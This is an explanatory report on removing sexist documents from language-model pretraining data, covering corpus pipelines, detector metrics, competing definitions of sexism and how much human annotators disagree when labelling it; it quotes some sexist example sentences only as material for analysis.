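# Removing sexist documents from language-model training data: why it is hard and why people disagree about what to remove

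## What it means to filter a training corpus for sexism

A large language model is a program that produces text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. It learns to do this in pretraining, the first stage of training, when developers run it over an enormous body of text, the pretraining corpus, and adjust its internal numbers to make the words that actually follow slightly more probable. Later training, called post-training, turns the model into an assistant or some other product. Most of a typical pretraining corpus comes from the web, and some of that text is sexist. Filtering the corpus for sexism means finding the sexist documents and deleting them before pretraining starts.

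The reason to filter is that a model trained to predict a corpus will continue new text in the ways that corpus made likely. If many documents complete "women are too emotional to" with "lead", the model becomes more likely to produce the same completion when a user types that opening. *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models* (2025) supports the general point with an experiment on toxicity, meaning language that a particular tool scores as rude, hateful or abusive. It varied the amount of toxic text in pretraining and found that models given more of it initially produced more toxic output.

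Existing surveys don't show how much of the web is sexist. In *What's in the Box?*, Luccioni and Viviano (2021) ran three hate-speech detection methods over about 5.8 million web pages, and the methods flagged between 4.02 and 6.38 percent of them. The flagged pages they describe mostly concern race, and a flag means only that a tool classified the page as hate speech. They worried that even a small share of such pages could lead a model to reproduce hateful language when prompted.

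### How developers build a corpus

Developers usually start with Common Crawl, a nonprofit's public archive of web pages. Common Crawl reports 2.2 billion pages in its November 2026 crawl alone, and developers combine many crawls. *Olmo 3* (2025), the technical report on an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, gives counts for nearly every step.

Its developers started from 104 web crawls. They extracted the readable text from each page's code, discarding menus and formatting, which gave them 252.6 billion documents. They then used simple rules to remove pages from known spam and adult sites, pages that were too short or too long, pages full of symbols or repeated phrases, and pages not in English. That left 38.8 billion documents, two-thirds of which were exact copies of others. Removing these, along with near-copies and passages that recurred across pages, left 9.7 billion. The developers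 sorted these by topic, scored them for quality and drew 3.15 billion into the final mix, about one in eighty of the original documents. Web pages supplied 76 percent of that mix, measured in tokens (words or pieces of words), and academic papers and computer code supplied most of the rest.

Developers already discard nearly everything they collect, so a filter for sexism would not disturb a natural record of human writing. It would, however, require a different kind of judgement. A program can find a duplicate or a page full of symbols by comparing and counting characters, but sexism lies in what a text means. Some pipelines already attempt judgements of meaning. *JoyAI-LLM Flash* (2026) describes one for English and Chinese pages that includes a dedicated classifier for "sensitive content".

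To build a filter of this kind for sexism, someone must first define sexism precisely enough for other people to apply the definition. People called annotators then label a sample of texts as sexist or not sexist, often with several annotators per text. Because annotators sometimes disagree, the developers need a rule for combining their labels, such as taking the majority label. They use the combined labels to train a detector, a model that scores how likely any new text is to be sexist. The developers then run the detector over the corpus, delete the documents with high scores and train the language model on the rest. Mistakes in the early steps affect the later ones. If the annotators don't label condescending praise as sexist, for example, the detector will tend to miss it too, across billions of documents.

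### Kinds of filter

Many filters in use skip part of that chain. *What Are They Filtering Out?* (Stranisci and Hardmeier, 2026) surveyed 55 model reports and sorted their filtering methods into eight categories, four of which matter most for sexism.

- A word list deletes any text that contains a term on a fixed list. The makers of C4, a widely used web corpus, removed every page with even one entry from the "List of Dirty, Naughty, Obscene, or Otherwise Bad Words".
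- A list of blocked sites removes everything from certain web addresses, whatever an individual page contains.
- A trained detector scores each text. *The Common Pile v0.1* (2025), which describes a corpus of public-domain and openly licensed text, used two toxicity detectors trained on labelled comments.
- A quality filter keeps text that resembles a chosen model of good writing. For GPT-3 the model was a mixture of Wikipedia, books and web pages that Reddit users had linked to.

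In *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data*, Longpre, Yauney and colleagues (2023) distinguish filters that select documents to remove, such as word lists and toxicity detectors, from quality filters, which select documents to keep. Luccioni and Viviano found little sign that a quality filter would also remove abuse. They divided their pages into three equal groups by a standard automatic measure of quality, and one hate-speech detector flagged 5.77 percent of the best group and 5.66 percent of the worst. Another detector flagged 3.47 percent of the best group and 5.09 percent of the worst, but that difference is still too small for the quality measure to separate abusive pages cleanly from the rest.

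### Thresholds, precision and recall

Filtering with a detector requires choosing a threshold, the score above which a text is removed. The Perspective API, a Google service that many studies in this field rely on, scores a text from 0 to 1 for how likely people are to perceive it as toxic. Its documentation suggests thresholds from 0.3 to 0.9, depending on the purpose, and Longpre and colleagues tried five values between 0.3 and 0.95. Lowering the threshold removes more of the targeted text but also more harmless text. Longpre and colleagues caution that a "toxic" document in their paper is one that triggered the classifier, whether or not a human reader would agree.

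An invented example shows how to count the errors. Suppose a corpus has 1,000 documents, 40 of them sexist, and a filter deletes 50.

| | Sexist | Not sexist | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deleted | 30 | 20 | 50 |
| Kept | 10 | 940 | 950 |
| Total | 40 | 960 | 1,000 |

Precision is the share of deleted texts that really belonged to the target class, here 30/50, or 0.60. Recall is the share of the target class that the filter deleted, here 30/40, or 0.75. It is easy to raise either one alone: deleting all 1,000 documents would give perfect recall and a precision of 0.04. Researchers therefore often report F1, which combines the two as

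F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

F1 is 0.67 in the example. For the filter that deletes everything, it is 0.08, because F1 stays close to the lower of precision and recall.

Accuracy, the share of all decisions that were right, is a poor guide when the target is rare. The filter in the table is 97 percent accurate, but a filter that deleted nothing would be 96 percent accurate. Real tools can also have high accuracy but detect the target poorly. *Shut Up and Let Me Enjoy My Otome* (2026), a study of toxicity among fans of otome games (romance games aimed mainly at women), tested the Perspective API on Reddit comments and measured an accuracy of 0.93, with a precision of 0.25 and a recall of 0.39. OpenAI's moderation tool was more accurate, at 0.95, but found only 6 percent of the toxic comments.

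### Measuring agreement between annotators

All of these figures presuppose that somebody knows which documents belong in the "sexist" column. In practice that knowledge comes from annotators, and raw agreement between them can mislead for the same reason that accuracy does: when most texts are harmless, two people will agree most of the time without sharing any idea of sexism. Kappa corrects for this by subtracting the agreement that chance alone would produce:

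kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

Two annotators who each call 10 percent of texts sexist can agree on 90 percent of all texts but on only a third of the texts that at least one of them would delete. In that case, both choose "sexist" for 5 percent of the texts, and at least one chooses it for 15 percent. Kappa adjusts for the agreement expected by chance. If the annotators had labelled at random at the same rates, both would have said "sexist" on 0.10 × 0.10 = 0.01 of the texts and both "not sexist" on 0.90 × 0.90 = 0.81, so chance agreement is 0.82. Kappa is then (0.90 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or about 0.44, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance agreement.

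In a study by Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues (2026), *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models*, two linguistics students judged whether to remove each of 500 web sentences. They agreed 85 percent of the time, with a kappa of 0.46. The students considered removal for any kind of harm, not only sexism. The researchers had also deliberately oversampled sentences on which automatic systems disagreed, so agreement might well have been different on ordinary web text.

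### Sexist documents, gender bias and toxicity

Deleting sexist documents is a narrower project than removing gender bias from a model, because a model can also learn gender associations from documents that aren't sexist. A model turns each word or text into a long list of numbers, called its representation. Training tends to give similar representations to words that occur in similar surroundings. "Nurse" ends up near "hospital", and also nearer to "she" than to "he" if the corpus mentions more female nurses than male ones. A concept can also have a representation, such as a consistent difference between the numbers for toxic texts and those for harmless ones. *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models* found that training on more toxic text gave models a representation of toxicity that was less entangled with other features, and also made them better at classifying toxic text.

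Thousands of unobjectionable sentences about nurses can teach a model to associate "nurse" with "she", and none of them would meet a sexism filter's criteria for removal. In *Guilt by Association*, Chen, West and Gonen (2026) gave nine models short prompts in which an unnamed person merely passes something stereotypically gendered, such as "Someone walked past a flower shop", and asked for the person's likely gender. When the scene included female-associated concepts, the models answered "female" 34.8 percent of the time, compared with 14.2 percent when the person was simply walking down the street. The prompts contain nothing sexist, and ordinary text could supply this kind of association, but the experiment does not trace it back to training documents, so it cannot show how much of it a filter would have prevented.

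A model's bias does not simply copy the proportions in its training data. *Voice, Bias, and Coreference* (2025) compared the genders that speech-translation models assigned to particular terms with how often each gender appeared for those terms in the training corpus. Masculine forms were more common in the corpus overall, but none of the models closely matched the corpus proportions for individual terms.

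Sexism also differs from toxicity, which is what most filters and most experiments on filtering target. An obscene rant about a referee can be toxic without being sexist. Sexist text that isn't overtly toxic causes more trouble for a filter. In *Identifying Different Layers of Online Misogyny*, Strathern and Pfeffer (2022) labelled 5,000 widely shared tweets that mentioned the account of Amber Heard, an actor who had accused her then husband Johnny Depp of domestic violence. They then scored the tweets with the Perspective API. Openly misogynistic tweets averaged 0.572. Tweets with implicit misogyny, such as sarcasm or insinuation, averaged 0.493, and their scores were spread almost evenly across the scale. A filter set at 0.7, which Strathern and Pfeffer give as Google's recommended threshold, would therefore keep a large part of them. One calm tweet that thanked Heard for proving that nobody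 will ever take male victims seriously scored only 0.28.

These tweets come from a single celebrity dispute, and misogyny, which the authors define as hatred or prejudice against women, is only part of sexism. But *Quantifying Stereotypes in Language* (2024) similarly found that toxicity scores could not effectively separate sexist texts from others in a broader collection of 13,631 texts, 1,809 of them sexist. Findings about toxicity filters therefore apply much better to openly abusive sexism than to polite sexism.

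### Three difficulties

People disagree about what counts as sexism. *Call me sexist, but* (2020), a study that used psychological questionnaires to build better sexism detectors, lists the lack of a comprehensive and universally agreed definition as its first challenge.

Developers train a detector to recognise abuse using examples of abuse, so they need the kind of material that the filter is supposed to remove. HateBERT, one of the filters that Stranisci and colleagues audited, is a language model further trained on posts from communities that Reddit had banned for abusive content.

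A filter with a small error rate can also delete many harmless documents when the corpus is large. Olmo 3's pool of web documents, for example, contains 9.7 billion after deduplication. Even if one in twenty were sexist, a filter that wrongly flagged 1% of the harmless documents would delete more than 90 million of them.

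## What counts as sexist: definitions and borderline documents

*Call me sexist, but* starts from the Oxford English Dictionary, which defines sexism as "prejudice, stereotyping, or discrimination, typically against women, on the basis of sex". People who accept this definition can still disagree about whether a particular web page is sexist, because it doesn't specify what counts as prejudice, or whether a page that describes discrimination is itself sexist. Researchers haven't settled these questions either. *Divided by discipline?* (Dutta, Banducci and Camargo, 2024) reviewed 48 studies of online sexism and misogyny and reports that many researchers fit their definitions to whatever they are trying to detect.

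Some researchers use "sexism" and "misogyny" interchangeably. Others follow the philosopher Kate Manne, whose distinction Dutta and colleagues cite. For Manne, sexism justifies a male-dominated order, largely by appealing to supposed natural sex differences, while misogyny enforces that order by policing women. By this distinction, a calm essay arguing that women are unsuited to politics would be sexist, and a threat against a woman running for office would be misogynistic.

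### Hostile and benevolent sexism

Many computer scientists borrow from a theory that the psychologists Peter Glick and Susan Fiske published with a questionnaire, *The Ambivalent Sexism Inventory* (1996). Glick and Fiske argue that sexist attitudes can feel positive to the person who holds them. *Hostile and benevolent sexism* describes a hostile and a benevolent attitude in each of three areas. On power, the hostile attitude is that men should dominate women, and the benevolent one is that men should protect them. On differences between the sexes, the hostile attitude belittles women and the benevolent one idealises them. On sexuality, the hostile attitude is that women manipulate men, and the benevolent one is that a man needs a woman's love. In this theory, both kinds of attitude help to justify traditional gender roles, so even a compliment can count as sexism.

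The *Ambivalent Sexism Inventory (ASI)*, as reproduced in EMERGE's University of California San Diego collection of survey measures, has 22 statements, which respondents rate from 0 (disagree strongly) to 5 (agree strongly). Eleven measure hostile sexism ("Women are too easily offended"). The other eleven measure benevolent sexism: four concern protection ("Women should be cherished and protected by men"), three concern women's supposed special virtues, and four concern intimacy. For six statements, agreement indicates less sexism, so the scorer subtracts the answer from 5. Strongly agreeing that "Men are complete without women" scores 0, for example. Averaging the results gives an overall score, or a separate score for each kind of sexism.

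The inventory measures a person's attitudes from 22 answers, and one answer alone is weak evidence of them, but a filter may have only one sentence to classify. Researchers have nevertheless applied the inventory's statements to text. *He said “who's gonna take care of your children when you are at ACL?”* (Chiril, Moriceau and colleagues, 2020) illustrates benevolent sexism with a sentence about women's purity that matches one of those statements almost word for word.

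### Three schemes for labelling text

*Call me sexist, but* makes the same move systematically. Its researchers collected statements from dozens of psychological questionnaires and sorted the sexist ones from seven of them into four categories. The result is a codebook, a set of written criteria for people who label texts:

- Behavioural expectations prescribe how women (and men) should behave to fit traditional gender roles. One example is that a woman shouldn't appear smarter than the man she is dating.
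- Stereotypes and comparisons describe properties that supposedly distinguish men from women, such as "Men are better leaders than women."
- Endorsements of inequality acknowledge that men and women are unequal and defend it, for instance by preferring men for certain jobs.
- Denials of inequality and rejections of feminism state that inequality no longer exists, or oppose feminism, or both.

Questionnaires record opinions, so these categories miss abuse that expresses no opinion. The researchers added a separate judgement about phrasing. Phrasing is sexist if it attacks someone because of their sex, and merely uncivil if the insult has nothing to do with sex. A text counts as sexist if either its content or its phrasing is sexist.

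New annotators used the codebook to label 678 tweets from each of two older sets, one collected as examples of benevolent sexism and the other as examples of hostile sexism. They labeled only 183 of the "benevolent" tweets and 278 of the "hostile" ones as sexist. The researchers give a tweet wishing that a woman would be hit by a bus as an example of one that is uncivil but not sexist. Because the annotators changed along with the criteria, the definition alone may not account for the whole difference between the old and new labels.

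Kirk, Yin and colleagues (2023), in *SemEval-2023 Task 10*, built the EDOS (Explainable Detection of Online Sexism) dataset from 20,000 comments on Reddit and Gab, a social network popular with the far right. They define sexist content as "any abuse, implicit or explicit" that targets women because of their gender, alone or combined with another identity such as race or religion. They divide this content into four categories and eleven finer types.

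| Category | Share of sexist comments | Finer types |
|---|---|---|
| Threats, plans to harm and incitement | 9% | Threats; encouraging others to harm women |
| Derogation | 47% | Negative descriptions; aggressive or emotional attacks; dehumanising attacks and overt sexual objectification |
| Animosity | 34% | Casual gendered slurs; stereotypes and claims of immutable difference; backhanded compliments; condescending advice |
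| Prejudiced discussion | 10% | Supporting the mistreatment of individual women; supporting discrimination against women as a group |

Since 2021, teams in the EXIST (sEXism Identification in Social neTworks) competitions have built detectors for sexist posts in English and Spanish. *Overview of EXIST 2021* (Rodríguez-Sánchez, Carrillo-de-Albornoz and colleagues, 2021) describes the competition's five categories of sexism. "Ideological and inequality" covers texts that discredit feminism, deny that inequality exists or present men as victims of gender-based oppression. "Stereotyping and dominance" covers false ideas about which roles suit women, and claims that men are superior. "Objectification" covers texts that reduce women to objects or demand certain physical qualities of them. The other two categories are sexual violence, which includes harassment and requests for sexual favours, and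 misogyny with non-sexual violence.

### Where the definitions differ

Under all of these schemes, a text can be sexist even if its writer meant no harm. Kirk and colleagues deliberately avoided sorting texts by the writer's motive, because motive is hard to judge without context. Their subcategory for casual slurs still depends on motive, since it separates insults that the writer does not intend as an attack on women from aggressive attacks. EXIST annotators record the author's intention, but only after they have judged the text sexist.

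Purpose matters much more in the Council of Europe's account of sexist hate speech, which Chiril and colleagues quote. It describes speech meant to humiliate or objectify women, undervalue their skills, frighten them or control them. Taxonomies of misogyny can be similarly narrow. One that Strathern and Pfeffer summarise consists of misogynistic insults, mistreatment, disparagement and gendered personal attacks, so a well-intentioned stereotype doesn't obviously fit in it.

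Benevolent sexism falls within all three labelling schemes. EDOS includes compliments that imply women are "innately frail, helpless or weak", and Rodríguez-Sánchez and colleagues cite advice to treat women like "a fragile glass" as an example of sexism that sounds friendly. Readers seem less sure that benevolent sexism is sexist than they are about other kinds. For *Call me sexist, but*, five crowdworkers labelled each of 764 questionnaire statements. The majority matched the questionnaires' own classification on all but 21, which were largely benevolent sexism or sexism against men. Khan, Jhumka and Pergola (2025), in *Explaining Matters*, likewise found the most complete disagreement among EDOS annotators on backhanded compliments.

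The schemes differ on whether sexism can target men. The codebook covers men's gender roles as well as women's, though its researchers stress that they don't endorse complaints of "reverse sexism" against feminism. EDOS covers only sexism against women. *Overview of EXIST 2025* (Plaza, Carrillo-de-Albornoz and colleagues, 2025) gives a general definition of sexism that includes people of any gender, but nearly all its categories are about women, and one counts it as sexist to present men as the oppressed sex. Chiara Rollero of the University of Turin explains that ambivalent sexism theory also covers men, but psychologists measure attitudes to men with a separate questionnaire. *Beyond Binary Classification* (2026), which describes a dataset of social media videos, has the widest scope and includes prejudice based on sexual orientation and gender identity.

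All three schemes count denying discrimination as sexism. The codebook and EXIST also include opposition to feminism, whereas EDOS does not list it and concentrates on texts that deny or excuse the mistreatment of women. Even the Ambivalent Sexism Inventory has a political element, because respondents score higher on hostile sexism if they disagree that feminists are making "entirely reasonable demands of men". In *Beyond Binary Classification*, one video labelled as denying inequality includes the question of how Spain can be patriarchal when it has more than 500 laws and measures that discriminate against men. Some people would call that sexism, while others would call it a mistaken, or even correct, claim about Spanish law.

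### Using and mentioning sexist language

A writer who asserts that women can't lead is using a sexist statement, while one who complains that her manager said so is only mentioning it. Gligorić, Cheng and colleagues (2024), in *NLP Systems That Can't Tell Use from Mention Censor Counterspeech*, illustrate this philosophical distinction with "Bananas have a peel," which uses the word "bananas," and "'Bananas' has seven letters," which mentions it. They point out that people arguing online often leave out the quotation marks that would make a mention easy to spot.

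Chiril and colleagues sort sexist content into remarks addressed to the target, descriptions of women in the third person, and reports of sexism someone experienced, and they treat only the first two as really sexist. EXIST's annotators label all three "sexist". Both projects use the same example, a tweet in which a woman describes dozing on the underground and waking to find a stranger's hand on her leg. Chiril and colleagues classify it as a report and therefore not sexist, while Plaza and colleagues, in EXIST, label it sexist with the intention "reported".

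Plaza and colleagues had reasons to define the label this way, since their competition also tests whether detectors can recognise intention. A developer who used the label but ignored the intention would delete complaints about sexism along with the sexism. In Chiril and colleagues' dataset of 11,834 French tweets, 4,047 had sexist content, and about 80 percent of those were reports of sexism. A filter that spared the reports would delete about 825 tweets instead of 4,047. Reports are probably much rarer on the web as a whole, since the researchers found tweets partly by searching for hashtags that women used to share such stories.

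Automatic systems have also struggled to distinguish using hateful language from mentioning it. Gligorić and colleagues tested models on hateful statements about various groups, not only women, and on experts' rebuttals. GPT-4 mistook 20 percent of the rebuttals for uses of hateful language. When asked to detect hate speech, it wrongly flagged 9 percent of them, and the Perspective API's toxicity score flagged 20 percent. Across rebuttals of both hate speech and misinformation, GPT-4 wrongly flagged 16 percent of those where it had confused mention with use and 5 percent of the others. These results are from 2024, and newer models may do better.

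The distinction between using and mentioning a sexist statement has limits as a rule for deletion. Quoting a sexist proverb with approval is as sexist as asserting it. The woman on the underground describes an act, and neither uses nor mentions a sexist statement. Both cases seem to depend on whether the writer endorses the sexism, which a reader often has to infer from the surrounding text.

### Nine kinds of document

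The table below applies the written criteria to nine kinds of document. Several entries are judgement calls because the criteria were designed for social media posts. "Hate speech" means the Council of Europe's description, "codebook" means the one in *Call me sexist, but*, and "EXIST" means its "sexist" label, without the later label for intention.

| Document | Hate speech | Codebook | EDOS | EXIST |
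|---|---|---|---|---|
| Casual gendered slur | Remove if meant to humiliate women | Unclear | Remove | Unclear |
| Joke about women drivers | Unclear | Probably remove | Remove | Remove |
| Compliment that assumes weakness | Keep | Remove | Remove | Remove |
| Religious advice on women's dress | Remove if it threatens or shames | Probably remove | Usually keep | Unclear |
| Claim about average sex differences | Keep | Depends on the trait | Remove if it calls the difference immutable | Remove if false |
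| Nineteenth-century novel | Keep | Unclear | Unclear | Probably remove |
| Victim's account quoting her abuser | Keep | Keep | Keep | Remove |
| Feminist critique quoting sexist text | Keep | Keep | Keep | Remove |
| Column attacking feminism | Usually keep | Remove | Remove if it denies or excuses discrimination | Remove |

The schemes treat the slur differently because people use gendered insults for many purposes. Kirk and colleagues give "Stop being such a little bitch", which a man might say to another man, as an example of casual use. EDOS still labels it sexist because the word traditionally describes women. The codebook requires an attack on someone because of their sex and separates this from everyday swearing, so annotators could reasonably label the sentence sexist or not sexist.

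Jokes are a little easier to classify. Kirk and colleagues expect most sexist jokes to fall under stereotypes, and Rodríguez-Sánchez and colleagues list "Woman driving, be careful!" as a sexist post. But the codebook reserves "not sexist" for texts that don't directly state a sexist opinion, and jokes often work by leaving the opinion unstated.

Religious advice on dress may count as sexist under one definition but not another. Suppose a page tells women to cover their hair as an act of devotion. It appears to meet the codebook's first criterion because it prescribes behaviour that fits a traditional gender role, and a page telling men to grow beards might meet it too. Neither page would count as sexist under EDOS, which requires abuse. If the first page added that women who dress otherwise are to blame for being raped, it would count under EDOS as support for mistreating women. *Multi-label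 Categorization of Accounts of Sexism using a Neural Framework* (2019) has a category for religion-based sexism, which covers "sexist discrimination or prejudices" that stem from scripture. Because that description already includes the word "sexist", it doesn't help an annotator decide whether the page is sexist.

Whether a claim about average differences between the sexes counts as sexist depends partly on whether it is true. EXIST's stereotyping category covers "false ideas about women", and the codebook covers properties that "supposedly" distinguish the sexes. *Call me sexist, but* gives "women are usually not as tall as men" as an acceptable rewriting of a sexist sentence about intelligence. The two sentences have the same form, so annotators have to rely on what they know or believe about height and intelligence. Height is an easy case, but annotators would have to know the research,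 or guess, to label a psychology paper reporting that men on average score higher on some spatial test. EDOS's criterion is whether the text asserts an immutable, natural or essential difference, so a paper that only reports averages would not count as sexist, but one that argues for a biological cause might, however good its evidence.

### From sentences to whole documents

The novel is hard to classify mainly because of its length. A character may say that women have no head for business, the narrator may describe his daughter as naturally timid, and the plot may turn on laws that prevent her from owning property. The character's remark need not be the author's view, while the narrator's description might reflect that view or be ironic. The plot depicts a sexist situation, which is enough for EXIST's label. *AI Wizards at EXIST 2026* (2026) shows that the 2026 competition still counted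 memes as sexist if they depicted a sexist situation. A filter that applied this criterion to fiction could remove much of the literature about women's lives before they could vote.

None of the criteria specifies how much sexism makes a document sexist. This rarely matters for a tweet. For a book or a long forum page, a developer could delete the whole document if any passage qualifies, if some minimum share does, or if the document as a whole promotes sexism. The developer could also delete only the offending passages, but that would leave gaps in the text. Deleting a document for any sexist passage is the simplest rule, and C4's makers used a version of it when they removed pages for containing a single listed word.

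Under that rule, long documents fare badly. If each passage has a probability *p* of being sexist, independently of the others, then a document of *n* passages contains at least one with probability

1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*.

If *p* is one in a thousand, a ten-passage article has about a 1 percent chance of being deleted and a 2,000-passage book has about an 86 percent chance. In practice, sexist passages cluster in particular documents, so the true figure for books would be lower, but the rule would still remove a larger share of books than of short pages.

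A minimum-share rule can leave sexist passages in long documents. A 300-page self-help book with one chapter on why wives should obey their husbands could fall well below the limit. On a forum page, one member may post that women are too emotional to be judges and six others may explain why he is wrong. A rule that deletes any page containing a sexist passage would remove all seven posts. A rule based on the page's overall message would keep the rebuttals along with the sexist post, but it requires a detector that can follow an argument across several authors.

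The problem remains when a page is split into sentences, because a sentence may be unclear on its own. Kirk and colleagues examined 100 comments that all of the top ten detectors in their competition had misclassified, and concluded that the human label was wrong for 24. They considered nine of those 24 possible grey areas, where more context or a slightly different reading of the guidelines could change the answer. Criticism of an individual woman was a common case. A reader often can't tell from a single comment whether the writer objects to what she did or is using her to make a point about women.

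### Narrow or broad?

People who favour a narrow definition, limited to threats, degradation and open hostility, can point out that it avoids most of the difficult cases in the table. The compliment, the religious page, the scientific paper and the political column all stay in the training data, and fewer documents are removed because an annotator misread them. The developer also has fewer moral and political disputes to settle on behalf of the model's users. Kirk and colleagues acknowledge this problem in their own work. All their annotators were women living in the UK, and the researchers write that their definition reflects a few cultural viewpoints, mostly Western and English-speaking. They add that the limits of sexism "are culturally contested" and that people may legitimately disagree about where to draw the line.

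Supporters of a broad definition reply that a narrow one misses the polite sexism that toxicity filters also tend to miss, and that polite sexism can still do harm. Rodríguez-Sánchez and colleagues cite Swim and colleagues (2001), who linked sexism without hatred to anger, depression and lower self-esteem in women, and Berg (2006), who found a relationship between non-violent sexism and post-traumatic stress. Both studies concern women's own experiences of sexism, so they give a reason to care about subtle sexism in general but don't measure the harm from training a model on it.

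Supporters also argue that subtle sexism is more common than open sexism, but the evidence is mixed. In the Twitter datasets that *Call me sexist, but* examined, most tweets were phrased civilly, so whether they were sexist depended on what they asserted. In EDOS, threats and derogation make up 56 percent of the sexist comments. Much of the rest isn't subtle either, because it includes casual slurs. Stereotypes, backhanded compliments, condescending advice and prejudiced discussion together make up about 25 percent. Kirk and colleagues chose forums known for sexism and selected many comments by keyword, so these shares probably overstate how much of the web's sexism is overt. The mix of overt and subtle sexism could be very different in books, advice pages and old newspapers.

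A developer can apply a broad definition selectively. With EDOS's finer types, for example, a filter could delete threats and dehumanising attacks, keep arguments about discrimination, and treat stereotypes according to the kind of document they appear in. This makes the choices more explicit, but it requires annotators to tell similar types apart, and the detectors in Kirk and colleagues' competition were much worse at this than at separating sexist comments from the rest. The best F1 score, averaged over the classes, was 0.87 for the yes-or-no question and 0.56 for the eleven types.

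## How much people disagree when they label text for sexism

Two people can apply the same written criteria to the same text and reach different answers. The organisers of the EXIST competition had six people label every tweet and kept all six labels, which made this disagreement easy to study. In *Learning Sexism Detection Using Multi-Agent Perspectivist Preference Optimization*, Mohammadi, Shahedi and colleagues (2026) analysed the competition's 2024 data, whose English part has 3,260 tweets and 348 annotators. On average, an annotator called 41.8 percent of their tweets sexist, but individual rates ranged from 10.5 to 93.0 percent.

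The researchers sorted the annotators into groups, mainly by how often they answered "sexist" and how often they agreed with the majority.

| Group | English annotators | Average share labelled sexist | Spanish annotators | Average share labelled sexist |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 75 | 22% | 67 | 27% |
| Middle | 224 | 44% | 234 | 47% |
| High | 49 | 64% | 89 | 68% |

These three groups are probably bands on a continuous range rather than distinct kinds of people. For the Spanish annotators, two groups scored better on the researchers' statistical criterion, but the researchers chose three, partly to match the English data.

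Part of the range also comes from differences between the tweets. Each set of six annotators labelled a separate batch of about 57 tweets, so the person who answered "sexist" 93 percent of the time may have had an unusually sexist batch. By a rough calculation, if the organisers had assigned the tweets at random and every annotator had applied the same standard, chance alone would have put nearly all the individual rates between about 22 and 61 percent. The real range is much wider, so the annotators probably did apply different standards, but they would have differed less if they had all labelled the same tweets.

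Comparing annotators only with others who read the same batch avoids this problem. On average, annotators agreed with the majority in their group of six 84.7 percent of the time, although one person's figure was only 43.5 percent. These figures slightly overstate agreement because each person's own vote counts towards the majority. People with similar backgrounds can also differ widely. In the Arabic MuDAS dataset, which *What Majority Labels Hide* (2026) describes, the rates of three annotators from the same dialect community ranged from 33.2 to 55.3 percent.

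### German, Chinese and English datasets

Petrak and Krenn (2022), in *Misogyny classification of German newspaper forum comments*, collected 6,600 comments from the website of an Austrian newspaper. Their eight annotators, seven of them experienced forum moderators, rated comments from 0 (no misogyny) to 4 (extreme misogyny). All eight rated the first 100 comments, and three rated each of the others. The researchers measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which resembles kappa but also works with more than two annotators and with ordered scales:

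alpha = 1 − (observed disagreement / disagreement expected by chance).

Alpha was only 0.36 when a 3 and a 4 counted as conflicting just as much as a 0 and a 4. For the same people and comments, it was 0.64 when the calculation took the order of the scale into account and penalised near misses less. It was 0.60 when the researchers reduced the ratings to yes or no, counting everything from 1 to 4 as yes.

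The yes-or-no figure can be roughly reproduced from the ratings. About a third of all ratings were above zero, so two picked at random would conflict 2 × 0.335 × 0.665, or 45 percent, of the time. Pairs of ratings for the same comment conflicted 17 percent of the time, which gives 1 − 0.17/0.45, or about 0.6. Even at that level of agreement, annotators would often disagree about what a filter should delete. Both saw misogyny in 30 percent of the pairs, while only one did in 17 percent. In 3.6 percent, one annotator saw no misogyny and the other saw strong or extreme misogyny.

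Agreement was higher in a Chinese dataset, *SWSR* (Jiang, Yang and colleagues, 2021). Three PhD students labelled 8,969 comments from the social network Sina Weibo, with a reported kappa of 0.82 for whether a comment was sexist. Before this, five annotators had labelled a trial sample of 100 comments, discussed their disagreements and revised the guidelines.

Khan and colleagues counted how often the three annotators for EDOS, the English dataset of Reddit and Gab comments, chose the same one of the eleven types of sexism. The table shows six of the types and covers only comments whose final label was sexist.

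| Type of sexism | All three agreed | Two agreed | All three differed | Comments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Casual gendered slurs | 28.9% | 49.5% | 21.5% | 910 |
| Negative descriptions | 17.9% | 50.0% | 32.1% | 1,024 |
| Threats of harm | 16.2% | 40.0% | 43.7% | 80 |
| Condescending advice | 2.9% | 39.7% | 57.4% | 68 |
| Stereotypes and immutable differences | 6.8% | 31.1% | 62.1% | 596 |
| Backhanded compliments | 0% | 20.9% | 79.1% | 91 |

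Across all eleven types, the annotators were unanimous on about 17 percent of the comments and chose three different labels for about 38 percent. Much of this disagreement need not affect a filter, since three annotators might label the same comment a threat, an incitement to harm and an aggressive attack, and all want to delete it. Overlap between labels could explain why threats, which are usually explicit, have such a high rate of complete disagreement. For backhanded compliments, it seems more likely that some annotators saw no sexism at all, but the table doesn't separate disagreement about the type of sexism from disagreement about whether a comment is sexist.

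The differences in agreement between these datasets don't show that Chinese speakers agree about sexism more than German speakers do, or that EDOS is the least reliable dataset, because the texts and the labeling questions also differ. Petrak and Krenn deliberately added comments that were hard to classify with an early detector, which would tend to lower agreement. Annotators choosing among eleven types also have far more ways to disagree than annotators answering yes or no.

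The annotators also had different training and instructions. EDOS's annotators first had to pass a 200-item test, and Kirk and colleagues told them to apply the guidelines and set aside their own beliefs. Petrak and Krenn wanted labels that reflected moderators' everyday judgement, so their guidelines did not strictly define misogyny.

High agreement can also mean that the annotators resemble one another. Almanea and Poesio (2022) note in *ArMIS* that agreement in earlier misogyny datasets ranged from about 0.45 to 0.96, and suggest that it is high when annotators happen to share biases. For example, three PhD students who have discussed the difficult cases may agree with one another much more than with the public.

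### Who disagrees

The evidence that annotators' sex explains disagreement about sexism is weak. EXIST's organisers gave every tweet to six people, a woman and a man from each of three age bands. Magnossão de Paula, Pathiyan Cherumanal and colleagues (2025), in *The Effects of Demographic Instructions on LLM Personas*, counted the labels for 7,958 of these tweets. Women answered "sexist" 45.9 percent of the time and men 45.2 percent, a difference that was not statistically significant. People aged 18 to 22 answered "sexist" about three percentage points less often than the older groups, a small but statistically significant difference.

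Women and men can label the same number of tweets sexist and still choose different tweets, and alpha between the women's labels and the men's was only 0.477. But alpha between any two age bands was similar, at 0.436 to 0.463. Agreement is modest whether the annotators are divided by gender or by age, so most of the disagreement may be between individuals and have little to do with either trait.

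A year before their study of the three groups, Mohammadi, Shahedi and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing the Reliability of LLMs Annotations in the Context of Demographic Bias*, had tried to measure the influence of demographic traits on the EXIST labels directly. They used a mixed-effects model, which estimates several sources of variation at once:

log-odds of "sexist" = effect of the annotator's traits + effect of the tweet + effect of the individual annotator + effect of the language.

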